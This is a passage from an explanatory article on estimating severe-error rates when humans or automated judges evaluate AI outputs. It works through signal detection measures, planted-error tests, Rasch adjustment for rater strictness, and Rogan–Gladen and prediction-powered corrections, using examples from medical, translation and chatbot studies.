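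|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.88 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

For evaluator A, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.05) is −1.645, so d′ is 0.253 + 1.645 = 1.90 and c is −½(0.253 − 1.645) = 0.70. Evaluator B catches a third more of the severe errors than A but is no better at telling good outputs from bad ones. B needs less evidence before using the severe label, and so also raises three times as many false alarms. Evaluator C misses the same share of severe errors as A, but C misses them because of trouble telling good outputs from bad ones. Training might therefore help C more than A.

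### A high threshold has many causes

Evaluator A's threshold is consistent with softening, but things other than tact can also raise a threshold. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, observers can adjust their cut-off to the rewards for hits and the penalties for false alarms. A crowdworker who fears losing pay over a false alarm has a financial reason to be cautious about reporting errors.

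Rarity can also raise the threshold. In *Adding noise can reduce response biases in addition to improving perceptual performance*, people had to identify letters hidden in visual noise, a task that gave them no reason to be polite. To create a response bias, the researchers made 80% of the letters consonants and 20% vowels, or the reverse.

How far rarity should move the threshold follows from the theory. Suppose a share p of outputs contains a severe error. An evaluator who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should use the severe label when the evidence favours a severe error by at least this ratio:

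β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

The best threshold is then c = ln β / d′. If 5% of outputs have severe errors, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, β is 19, and an evaluator with a d′ of 1.9 should set c at about 1.55. This threshold minimizes the evaluator's mistakes without softening any judgments. The evaluator would still flag only 27% of the severe errors and 0.6% of the other outputs, for a reported rate of 2.0% instead of 5%.

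A threshold that suits the stakes can still give a badly wrong error rate. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is zero. At that threshold, the same evaluator would catch 83% of severe errors but also flag 17% of the other outputs, and the reported rate would be about 20%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking AI work as a detection task and describes over-reliance on AI as a threshold "too lenient for the stakes".

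Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and read softening as a lack of ability. For example, an evaluator who notices 90% of severe errors and has a false-alarm rate of 2% has a d′ of 3.34. If, out of tact, they downgrade a random 40% of their "severe" ratings, their hit rate falls to 54% and their false-alarm rate to 1.2%. The threshold rises from 0.39 to 1.08, as it should, but d′ also falls to 2.36, although the evaluator notices exactly as much as before. This happens because the formulas assume that a cautious evaluator holds back on the least clear cases, while this one sometimes softens glaring errors too.

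A shift in the cut-off also doesn't show whether it arose in perception or in decision-making. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* points out that in simple two-choice tasks, the same shift can come from how an animal perceives a stimulus or from how it decides what to do. Similarly, the overdose may have looked less alarming to evaluators, or they may have been alarmed and held back. Finding out which requires repeating the measurements under different conditions.

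### What a neutral label should change

One such condition is the label. Half the evaluators, chosen at random, could answer the question "Is this answer harmful?" and the other half "Could someone who followed this answer need hospital treatment?". Both questions should pick out the same dangerous medical answers, but only the first one passes judgment. The explanations for a low rate predict different results:

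| Explanation | Hit rate with the neutral question | False-alarm rate | What happens to ability and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators soften | Rises | Rises somewhat | Threshold falls, ability stays about the same |
| Evaluators miss the errors | No change | No change | No change in either |
| "Harmful" is too strong a word for many people | Rises | Rises somewhat | Threshold falls, ability stays about the same |

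Let n be the share of severe errors that evaluators notice and r the share of those that they record as severe, so the hit rate is n × r. A new label can change r, but it can't make evaluators notice errors they have already missed. If the new label raises the hit rate from 0.60 to 0.80, evaluators must have noticed at least 80% of the severe errors. Under the old label, r was therefore at most 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, so evaluators failed to record as severe at least a quarter of the errors they had noticed.

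This reasoning fails if the neutral question makes people more observant. Someone who has to think about hospital treatment may look at the dose again. If that raised the hit rate (H) from 0.60 to 0.80 while the false-alarm rate (F) stayed at 0.05, d′ would increase from 1.90 to 2.49. But d′ would also increase if raters stopped softening their judgments at random, so the result would need support from another test.

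The table also shows that a change of label can't separate softening from an effect of the wording. To separate them, researchers have to keep the question the same and vary who will see the answers. If only the wording matters, the audience should make no difference. But if evaluators use the severe label more often when they know that the developer won't see their forms, they were probably softening their judgments for the developer.

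Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence on neutral labels in *Judging facts, judging norms*, a study of how people apply simple rules. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum, and collected 2,000 images or comments for each. One group of crowdworkers saw the rule and said whether each item broke it. Another group never saw the rule and only said whether each of three features, such as a high sugar content, was present. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a person reported any of the three. Twenty people in each group judged every item.

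Asking people whether an item broke a rule should logically give the same result as asking them about the facts that would make it a violation, but people were less likely to report the violation than the facts. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and forum comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The counting method could explain part of the gap, since three questions give a careless worker three chances to say "yes". It can't explain all of it, because people were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features when they were judging a violation.

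Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap. It remained when the second group was told what the judgment was for, such as deciding whether the clothes suited an office. Asking about "compliance" instead of "violation" made no significant difference either, although switching between positive and negative wording affects answers in many surveys. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a wrong accusation can hurt someone, which isn't a risk when describing a dog's size.

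Evaluators might give a chatbot's answer the same benefit of the doubt, and would then report severe errors more often when asked about consequences than when asked about harm. The effect may be smaller, though, because a chatbot can't suffer from a false accusation, and because the gap was widest where the facts were debatable, and a tenfold overdose isn't debatable. The factual questions produced more reports of violations, but Balagopalan and colleagues had no correct answers to compare them with. They therefore couldn't calculate hit and false-alarm rates, and it isn't known whether those reports were more accurate.

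### Planting errors

Researchers can get the correct answers by making the errors themselves. A test with planted errors could work like this:

1. Specialists collect outputs that they have checked and found free of severe errors.
2. They copy some of the outputs and change one thing in each copy, such as a dose. Other specialists confirm how severe the new error is.
3. Each evaluator rates a mixture of altered and unaltered outputs on the normal form, without seeing both versions of any output.
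4. The researchers calculate H from the altered outputs and F from the unaltered ones. They also record every milder label that an evaluator attached to the altered passage.

The milder labels are the most useful part because they show that the evaluator noticed something. An evaluator who labels the wrong dose "minor" may have softened the judgment, or may not have known that the dose could kill. If the evaluator marks nothing, they probably missed the error, although they might have seen it and not reported it.

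*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from PCMedProject, describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians read 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. The physicians could edit the drafts before "sending" them, and four of the drafts contained planted errors. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one faulty reply.

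Haste or trust in the drafts is a more likely explanation than tact, because a physician who spotted an error could correct it without criticizing anyone. In the same experiment, 75% of the physicians said the drafts were safe. If the researchers had asked only for that opinion, they could not have known how many errors the physicians missed.

The unaltered outputs matter as much as the altered ones, because if a test counts only hits, an evaluator can get a perfect score by calling everything harmful. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends placing true but surprising statements next to the errors to reveal which evaluators are merely suspicious.

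Small samples also make hit rates hard to estimate. If an evaluator catches all four planted errors, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. A common correction adds half a hit and one extra error to the count, which gives a usable but rough estimate of H = 4.5/5 = 0.90. To estimate a hit rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points either way, researchers need roughly 92 independent judgments of planted errors. If they also want severe errors to be as rare as in an ordinary sample, say 5%, they need about 1,840 outputs. Planting errors in a larger share of outputs reduces the number needed, but the experiment with letters suggests that people change their threshold when a category becomes more common, so evaluators may be stricter in the test than in their normal work.

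Planted errors also have to resemble the errors the model makes. A changed number is easy to plant and gives the evaluator something to check, but a missing warning is harder to notice. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, notes that finding an omission means recognizing what isn't there. If researchers plant only false statements, they'll probably overestimate how many severe errors evaluators catch.

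### Polite chatbots and false answers

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin used planted errors to measure both ability and threshold in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. They gave 196 students a hard 30-question multiple-choice quiz. A simulated chatbot helped 120 of the students, but gave a plausible but false answer to 9 of the questions. Its tone was neutral for 68 students, and for the other 52 it used polite phrases such as "with respect". One of the four options always matched the chatbot's false answer, so the researchers could see who had believed it.

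Pak and colleagues counted a hit when a student accepted a correct answer and a false alarm when a student accepted a false one. On an evaluation form the coding is reversed, and a hit means catching an error. A "conservative" student in their study is slow to trust the chatbot, like an evaluator with a low threshold for reporting errors. The researchers used A′ and B″, two substitutes for d′ and c that don't assume bell curves.

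| Measure | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate of accepting correct answers | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Reported rate of accepting false answers | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Ability (A′, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Caution about accepting answers (B″, from −1 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Students who used the polite chatbot were slightly better at telling true answers from false ones and more cautious about accepting either. Both differences were statistically significant. They also found the quiz more mentally demanding, so the researchers suspect the polite phrasing made them pay more attention. The phrasing may also have struck them as odd.

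The published rates, however, are inconsistent with the quiz scores. If the polite group accepted 62% of the correct answers and 20% of the false ones, its average score could be no higher than 0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.67, yet it scored 0.69. The rates and scores are consistent if the rates are shares of all 30 questions. Students would then have accepted about 83% of the neutral chatbot's false answers and 67% of the polite one's. On an evaluator's scale, these group averages give a d′ of roughly 0.4 for the neutral chatbot and 0.8 for the polite one, and a c of roughly 1.2 and 0.8. Politeness would still have made students better at telling false answers from correct ones and more willing to reject answers, but they would have missed far more false answers than the published figures imply.

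The study concerns the chatbot's politeness rather than the evaluator's, and the students were trying to win points on a quiz, not grade errors. It is useful here mainly as an example of method. If the researchers had reported only how often students accepted false answers, they couldn't have told whether the polite chatbot had made students more discerning or just more suspicious. It seems to have done some of both. The result also fits what Hosking and colleagues found about authoritative answers.

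### When the comment and the score disagree

Evaluators sometimes mention an error in a comment without lowering the score to match. To detect this, researchers collect both scores and comments, and a second person who can't see the scores judges how severe an error each comment describes. If an evaluator comments that a dose could be fatal but gives the answer 4 out of 5, they noticed the danger but didn't reflect it in the score. The method needs no planted errors, so researchers can also apply it to finished evaluations that include scores and comments.

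In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records, and their comments described 11 cases of false or inaccurate content in the summaries written by AI. They labelled only one of these a hallucination, so an error count based on that label would have missed the other ten. In the labelled case, the summary said that a doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse, but according to the record, the patient had tolerated the lower dose well. Some raters may have avoided "hallucination" because it sounded harsh, or they may have thought that the word, which is also a technical term for invented content, didn't apply to an ordinary inaccuracy.

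Small mismatches mean little, because people's scores vary anyway. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), one assessor of graduate students' essays wrote "Decent number of citations" three times and gave scores of 6, 7 and 8. Another accidentally graded the same essay twice on different days, and four of the nine scores changed by a point. Researchers should therefore look for large mismatches, or many small ones that mostly point in the same direction.

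Many comments are also too vague to use. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that evaluators flagged hallucinations in 50 of 1,469 AI responses from African primary care. When the researchers later used the evaluators' comments to sort these by cause, 20 lacked a sufficient explanation. A comment can only expose a softened rating if the evaluator is franker in the comment than in the rating. If the evaluator softens both, the comment matches the rating, just as it does when the evaluator missed the error.

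A confusing form can even cause a mismatch, as may have happened in the study by Oliveira and colleagues. A form that asks for one overall judgment of severity and a comment explaining it would be less confusing.

### Asking in private

A more direct test is to ask the evaluators. After they hand in their forms, someone with no connection to the developer could interview them about a few outputs with known errors, promising that the developer won't see the answers. The interviewer should begin with an open question, such as "What would happen to a parent who followed this advice?" If the evaluator immediately mentions the overdose, they probably knew about it when they called the answer acceptable. If they see nothing wrong, the interviewer can point to the sentence with the dose. An evaluator who is then surprised most likely missed the error.

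No published study of language model ratings appears to have interviewed evaluators this way. Evaluators may first notice an error during the interview, and some will claim they saw it while rating because they would rather seem tactful than careless. Interviewers can estimate how common such claims are by also pointing to some correct sentences and counting how often people say they had noticed an error there. The interview should take place soon after the rating, before evaluators forget what they thought.

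Asking for reasons on the form is easier but less private. Balagopalan and colleagues had people choose the facts that justified their verdict. On part of their data, they found no significant difference between giving the verdict before assessing the facts and giving it after. This is a reason to doubt that listing errors first will by itself make evaluators more willing to use a severe label.

### A second pass over the same translations

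If evaluators miss errors, a second reading should turn up new ones. If they soften their judgments, it should lead them to raise the severity of errors they have already marked, at least when the reason for being tactful has gone. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators do such a second reading of news translated, mostly by machine, from English into German and from Chinese into English. Three translators marked the errors in each document and gave each error a category and a severity, major or minor. One later reviewed their own marks, and the other two reviewed each other's. The researchers didn't tell them whose marks they were seeing.

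The table shows what happened for every 100 errors marked in the first pass.

| Second pass | Chinese–English, own marks | Chinese–English, colleague's marks | English–German, own marks | English–German, colleague's marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 81 | 62 | 83 | 67 |
| Deleted | 11 | 25 | 10 | 21 |
| Changed | 8 | 13 | 6 | 12 |
| New errors added | 30 | 59 | 41 | 55 |

When translators reviewed their own annotations, they marked about four new errors for every one they changed in Chinese–English, and about six in English–German. Changes included any edit to the severity, the category or the exact words marked, so upgrades from minor to major must be rarer still. Riley and colleagues don't report the number of severity changes separately. Some of the new errors may have been false alarms, but the second pass also brought separate groups of translators closer to agreement, which random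 false alarms wouldn't do.

Evaluators in this setting left out far more errors than they regraded. This is good evidence of missed errors, from experienced professionals who do such work regularly, but weaker evidence against softening. Translators who were reluctant to write "major" the first time may have felt the same the second time, since the form and audience hadn't changed. They also had little reason to be tactful about machine translations. The table doesn't separate major errors from minor ones, so most of the new errors may have been minor.

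Riley and colleagues also planted false error marks to see whether translators would trust them. In one document per language pair, they randomly picked one or two words that nobody had marked and labelled them a major error. Translators deleted 82% of these marks in Chinese–English and 71% in English–German. They kept 13% and 25% unchanged, although a few people were responsible for much of this, including one who kept 79%. They edited only 4% to 5% in some other way, so they rarely compromised by reducing the error from major to minor, as a tactful reviewer reluctant to contradict a colleague might have done.

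Researchers could test for softening better in the second pass by changing one thing between the readings. They might replace "major" with a description of the consequences, or tell evaluators that the developer won't see the second set of marks. They would then count errors that evaluators now rate as more severe separately from newly marked errors. A control group would repeat the task with nothing changed, because evaluators find more errors just by reading again.

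### Near-perfect scores in Kenya

Without such a test, even a careful study may not show why an error rate is low. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, compared five language models with Kenyan clinicians. The researchers sampled 507 short descriptions of typical cases that nurses had written. Six experienced family physicians, working in pairs, rated the advice from the clinicians and the models without knowing who had written which answer. They scored it on 11 criteria, each from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

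| Criterion | Clinicians' mean | Models' means |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm possible if someone follows the advice | 3.16 | 4.29 to 4.68 |
| Harm unlikely if someone follows the advice | 3.68 | 4.54 to 4.81 |
| No critical information missing | 2.58 | 4.16 to 4.68 |

The models' scores for severity of harm are close to the maximum. They may have given very safe advice, or the physicians may have been lenient or missed dangerous details. A hypothetical set of ratings shows why the scores can't settle this. Suppose the 507 answers from one model received 380 fives, 100 fours, 22 threes and 5 ones, which gives a mean of 4.68. There are at least two ways to arrive at these numbers:

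- The model gave 5 dangerous answers, and the physicians scored all of them 1. The true rate of severe errors is 1.0%.
- The model gave 25 dangerous answers. The physicians scored 5 of them 1 and the other 20 no worse than 3. The true rate is 4.9%.

The recorded scores are identical, so no statistical analysis of them could reveal which is true.

General leniency is an unlikely explanation for the study's gap between models and clinicians. The physicians who scored the models gave the clinicians a mean of 3.16 for severity of harm, with a standard deviation of 1.07. Those figures are possible only if the physicians gave a good number of ones and twos, so they were clearly willing to score harshly. When the two physicians in a pair differed by one point, the researchers kept the lower score, which works against positivity bias.

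Missed errors are harder to exclude. The clinicians' answers had a median length of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. A single wrong dose is easier to overlook in a long, well-organized answer, and evaluators in other studies have rated answers higher simply for being longer. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that the style may have revealed which answers came from a model. Agreement between the physicians was also low, ranging from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models' answers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This measure tends to be low when nearly all scores are fours and fives, but these values still give little reason to think that two physicians would notice the same rare danger.

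Settling disagreements between evaluators can also hide a severe error. In the Kenyan study, physicians whose ratings differed by more than one point discussed the answer, and a third decided if they couldn't agree. A physician who had correctly given a 1 might have been persuaded to raise it. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study in Rwanda, where the two best models averaged about 4.5 out of 5. The researchers removed 18 of 524 questions because the evaluators' disagreements remained unresolved. A severe error that only one evaluator noticed would lead to this kind of disagreement. The removed questions make up 3.4% of the sample, a share as large as many published rates of severe error.

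Both studies could have tested their evaluators with little extra work. The Kenyan physicians were already rating a mixture of answers from unnamed sources, so the researchers could have added a few dozen model answers with planted dosing errors without changing the form or the instructions. If the physicians had given nearly all of the altered answers a 1, their high scores for the other answers would be far more convincing.

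## Correcting the reported rate with statistics

Researchers can sometimes estimate the true error rate afterwards, even when evaluators are lenient or miss errors. The many-facet Rasch model compares evaluators with each other and adjusts for differences in their strictness. The Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects the reported rate, but researchers need to know how often the evaluators are wrong.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient evaluators

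In the Google translation study, the strictest translator gave about 80% more penalty points than the most lenient one for similar work. A model whose outputs mostly go to a strict evaluator will look worse than it is.

Education researchers have long used the many-facet Rasch model to separate the quality of a piece of work from the strictness of the person marking it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to ratings of hate speech. If higher scores mean better outputs, the equation is:

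ln(P_nijk / P_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

P_nijk is the probability that evaluator j gives output n the score k on item i. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of that score against the next lower one. The terms on the right are:

- θ_n, the quality of the output.
- δ_i, the difficulty of the item. An item can be a question on the form, such as one about accuracy, and outputs get lower scores on difficult items.
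- α_j, the strictness of the evaluator. Lenient evaluators have negative values.
- τ_k, the threshold for score k, which sets how hard it is to get that score instead of the one below.

Suppose a form has one item, with difficulty 0, and three scores: severe error, minor error and no error. The thresholds are −1 for "minor" and 1 for "no error". One evaluator is strict (α = 1) and the other lenient (α = −1). Every answer from model A has a quality of 1, and every answer from model B has a quality of 0. The equation then gives these probabilities:

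| Model and evaluator | Severe error | Minor error | No error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, strict evaluator | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Model A, lenient evaluator | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| Model B, strict evaluator | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Model B, lenient evaluator | 6% | 47% | 47% |

If the strict evaluator rates only model A and the lenient one only model B, the reported severe-error rates are 21% and 6%, although model A is better. The ratings alone can't reveal the mistake, because they could also occur if model A were worse. To measure the difference in strictness, both evaluators have to rate some of the same answers. On model B's answers, the strict evaluator is as likely to choose "minor" as "severe", while the lenient one is 7.4 times as likely to choose "minor" as "severe". The natural logarithms of 1 and 7.4 are 0 and 2, so the evaluators differ in strictness by 2. Researchers can then calculate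 that an evaluator halfway between the two would find severe errors in 6% of model A's answers and 21% of model B's.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, recommend this model for scores of language model outputs, with the prompt as the item. They combined it with a model of pairwise comparisons and fitted both to GPT-4's judgments of other chatbots. Their corrected ranking ordered about one in ten pairs of chatbots differently from a simple ranking. They had also corrected for other biases, such as a preference for long answers, so strictness explains only part of the difference.

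### Leniency that everyone shares

The Rasch model can't detect a bias that all the evaluators have in common. If every output's quality and every evaluator's strictness go up by the same amount c, the predictions stay the same:

(θ_n + c) − δ_i − (α_j + c) − τ_k = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

For example, the model predicts 6% severe ratings both for answers of quality 0 rated by evaluators with a strictness of −1 and for answers of quality 1 rated by evaluators with a strictness of 0. Researchers usually choose between such solutions by setting the average strictness to zero, which assumes that the panel as a whole is unbiased. Collecting more ratings doesn't help because, as Katoch and colleagues point out about automated judges, more data from a skewed judge only narrows the interval around a biased estimate.

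To detect leniency that all the raters on a panel share, researchers need a reference point from outside the panel. Sachdeva and Boudol took values for the hatefulness of comments and the difficulty of questions from an earlier project, in which 11,143 people had labelled 50,070 comments. With those values fixed, they could measure how strict language models were relative to people, but they couldn't tell whether the people were right. For severe errors, the reference point could be a set of outputs with planted errors.

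A single strictness value also describes softening poorly, because softening affects only severe errors. Researchers can add a term for each combination of evaluator and item, as Sachdeva and Boudol did, to identify an evaluator who is lenient about harm but not about grammar. But this term again shows only how the evaluator differs from the others.

The estimated thresholds can also show that raters aren't using a scale as intended. In the hate speech project, a question about genocide had five possible answers. Its creators reduced them to two after finding that the thresholds didn't work properly for human raters.

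### From the reported rate to the true rate

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to automated judges, and the algebra is the same for human evaluators.

Let π be the true severe-error rate, R the reported rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Evaluators correctly flag a share Se of the outputs with a severe error and wrongly flag a share 1 − Sp of the others. The reported rate is the sum of the two:

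R = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms with π gives:

R = (Se + Sp − 1) × π + (1 − Sp)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (R + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If evaluators report severe errors in 3% of outputs, and they report 60% of all severe errors with no false alarms, the estimated true rate is 0.03 / 0.60 = 5%. The calculation is the same whether they missed the other 40% or rated them as less severe, so researchers can correct the rate without knowing why it is low. However, the cause must have the same effect in the test that measures sensitivity (the 60% here). Evaluators who soften their ratings to please a developer may stop doing so if they know they are being tested.

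The same method works for forms with more than two labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, evaluators recorded 30 severe errors and 170 minor ones. If a test shows that they record 60% of severe errors as severe and the other 40% as minor, the true number of severe errors is 30 / 0.60 = 50. Of the 170 "minor" errors, 0.40 × 50 = 20 were severe, which leaves 150 that were minor.

Lee and colleagues tried this correction in a simulation with a judge that avoided the ends of a six-point scale. Of 1,000 simulated items, 50 belonged in the worst category. The judge put an average of 39.8 items in that category, and the correction raised the figure to 53.7. It also doubled the standard error, from 1.9 to 3.8. To use this method, researchers need enough known examples of every category, and those of the worst category are the hardest to find.

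### Why rare errors make the correction fragile

When severe errors are rare, almost all outputs have none, and evaluators could wrongly flag any of these. A small change in specificity can therefore change the estimate a lot. The table assumes 1,000 outputs, a reported rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 0.60.

| Specificity | False alarms among the 30 flags | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 5.0% |
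| 0.99 | About 10 | 3.4% |
| 0.98 | About 20 | 1.7% |
| 0.97 | 30 | 0% |

At a specificity of 0.96, the estimate is −1.8%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the estimate is negative whenever the reported rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, and that a negative rate is meaningless. Sensitivity has a smaller effect here. With perfect specificity, lowering sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.50 raises the estimate only from 5% to 6%.

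False alarms can even make the reported rate too high. Missed errors and false alarms cancel out when the true rate equals (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp). With a sensitivity (Se) of 0.60 and a specificity (Sp) of 0.99, this rate is about 2.4%. If the true rate is lower, evaluators will report more severe errors than there are, even though they catch only 60% of the real ones.

The problem gets worse as errors get rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the social media company Pinterest estimates how often its users see content that breaks its rules. If 0.1% of views are of such content, and the labelling system catches 90% of it but wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, about half the flags are false and the reported rate is 90% too high.

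Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate internally. One of its triggers for applying the correction is a false-alarm rate of about a tenth of the reported rate. For a reported rate of 3%, that would mean a specificity below 0.997. The rule suits a system that catches most violations, but a rate reported by human evaluators with a sensitivity of 0.60 would need the correction even if they never raised a false alarm.

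Researchers can't assume perfect specificity just because they have seen no false alarms. If evaluators flag none of 100 outputs that have no severe error, their false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. In that case, all the flags behind a reported rate of 3% could be false. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 such outputs with no false alarms. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity and Sensitivity* (2020) found that many COVID-19 antibody surveys with low reported rates didn't adjust for test errors.

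### How uncertain the corrected rate is

A calibration set is a group of outputs whose true status researchers know, which they use to measure sensitivity and specificity. Because the set is limited in size, both measurements are uncertain. Lee and colleagues use this approximation for the variance of the corrected rate:

Var(π) ≈ [R(1 − R)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

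Here n is the number of outputs in the evaluation, m₁ is the number of calibration outputs with a severe error, and m₀ is the number without one. Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to each calibration count, and about two of each to the evaluation count, to make the interval more reliable in small samples. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly.

Suppose evaluators flag 30 of 1,000 outputs. In the calibration set, they catch 60 of 100 severe errors and wrongly flag 5 of 500 other outputs. The corrected rate is 3.4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.9% to 5.9%. An interval that ignores the evaluators' mistakes would run from 1.9% to 4.1%.

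Rating more outputs narrows the interval only up to a point. Even if the evaluators rated an unlimited number and still reported 3%, the interval would run from about 1.5% to 4.8%, because the researchers would know no more about sensitivity and specificity.

Lee and colleagues tested their method in simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while their method's intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

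When errors are rare, most of the calibration set should consist of outputs without a severe error. A formula in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a ratio of nearly six outputs without a severe error to one with a severe error for the example. The ideal ratio depends on the rates researchers are trying to measure, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot of about ten outputs of each kind.

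### When specialists should just rate the outputs

Instead of checking 600 outputs to build a calibration set, specialists could check 600 randomly chosen outputs and report the severe-error rate directly. In the example, this would give an interval of roughly 2% to 5%, narrower than the one from correcting the evaluators' ratings. Researchers would also not have to find 100 severe errors.

Choi and colleagues worked out when calibration saves specialist labels, and tested this on automated judges that each checked another model's multiple-choice answers. Calibration could save labels for only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and model on a text benchmark, and for none on a benchmark with images. The correction is more worthwhile when planted errors are easy to make or when researchers can reuse one calibration set for several evaluations.

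In another method, prediction-powered inference, specialists check a random sample of the outputs that the evaluators rated, and researchers add the average difference between the two sets of ratings to the reported rate. Suppose specialists find 20 severe errors in 500 outputs where evaluators recorded 12. The difference is 8 in 500, or 1.6 percentage points, which raises a reported rate of 3% to 4.6%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. A tuned version gives the evaluators' ratings less weight if they are inaccurate.

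However, prediction-powered inference requires the checked sample to resemble the full set of outputs. Lee and colleagues show that its results are biased if severe errors are more common in the sample, as they usually are in a test with planted errors. The Rogan–Gladen estimator doesn't have this problem as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It is therefore the better choice for tests with planted errors, while prediction-powered inference suits a random check by specialists.

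### When sensitivity and specificity are too low

The estimator divides by Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J. If J is zero, evaluators are as likely to flag a good output as a bad one, and their ratings contain no information about the true rate. If J is small, the correction magnifies errors in its inputs. With a sensitivity of 0.10 and a specificity of 0.98, J is 0.08, so a reported rate that is one percentage point too high by chance makes the corrected rate 12.5 points too high.

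*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends publishing J and making weaker claims when J is low. It also cites earlier work in epidemiology showing that the corrected estimate can be less accurate overall than the raw one.

Correcting two models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity can also make a comparison between them less accurate. In one of Fiedler's tests, an automated judge marked answers to biology questions by two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction widened that false deficit to 33 points, and every value in the 95% interval had Gemma behind.

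Human evaluators could cause the same problem if one model's errors are harder to notice. Suppose two models both have a true severe-error rate of 5%, but one writes cautiously and the other authoritatively. Evaluators raise no false alarms, and they catch 60% of the cautious model's severe errors and 30% of the authoritative model's, so they report rates of 3% and 1.5%. If researchers correct both rates using a sensitivity of 0.60, they get 5% and 2.5%. The authoritative model still appears to make half as many severe errors, and the gap has grown from 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. This is a realistic concern, because Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors in authoritative answers. Researchers should therefore measure sensitivity separately for each model they compare.

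### When evaluators report no severe errors

A reported rate of zero can carry little information. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check decided whether each test conversation had failed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects.

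When the reported rate is zero, the numerator of the estimator is Sp − 1, so the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. Researchers can still set an upper limit on the true rate if they know the sensitivity. If evaluators flag none of 1,000 outputs, the underlying rate at which they flag outputs is probably below 0.3%. With a sensitivity of 0.60, the true rate is then probably below 0.5%. But the check had caught none of the 23 defects, so its sensitivity could have been zero, in which case the reported rate would be zero even if every conversation went wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a result puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data.

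The check relied only on technical failures, such as a missing reply, and a few fixed rules. It did not use the scores or notes of the language model judging the conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, that model noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or order confirmation, and the model scored 113 of those under "brand voice" because the form had no suitable category. Similarly, if a panel of people never used the worst label, their reported rate would be zero however many dangerous answers they described in their comments.

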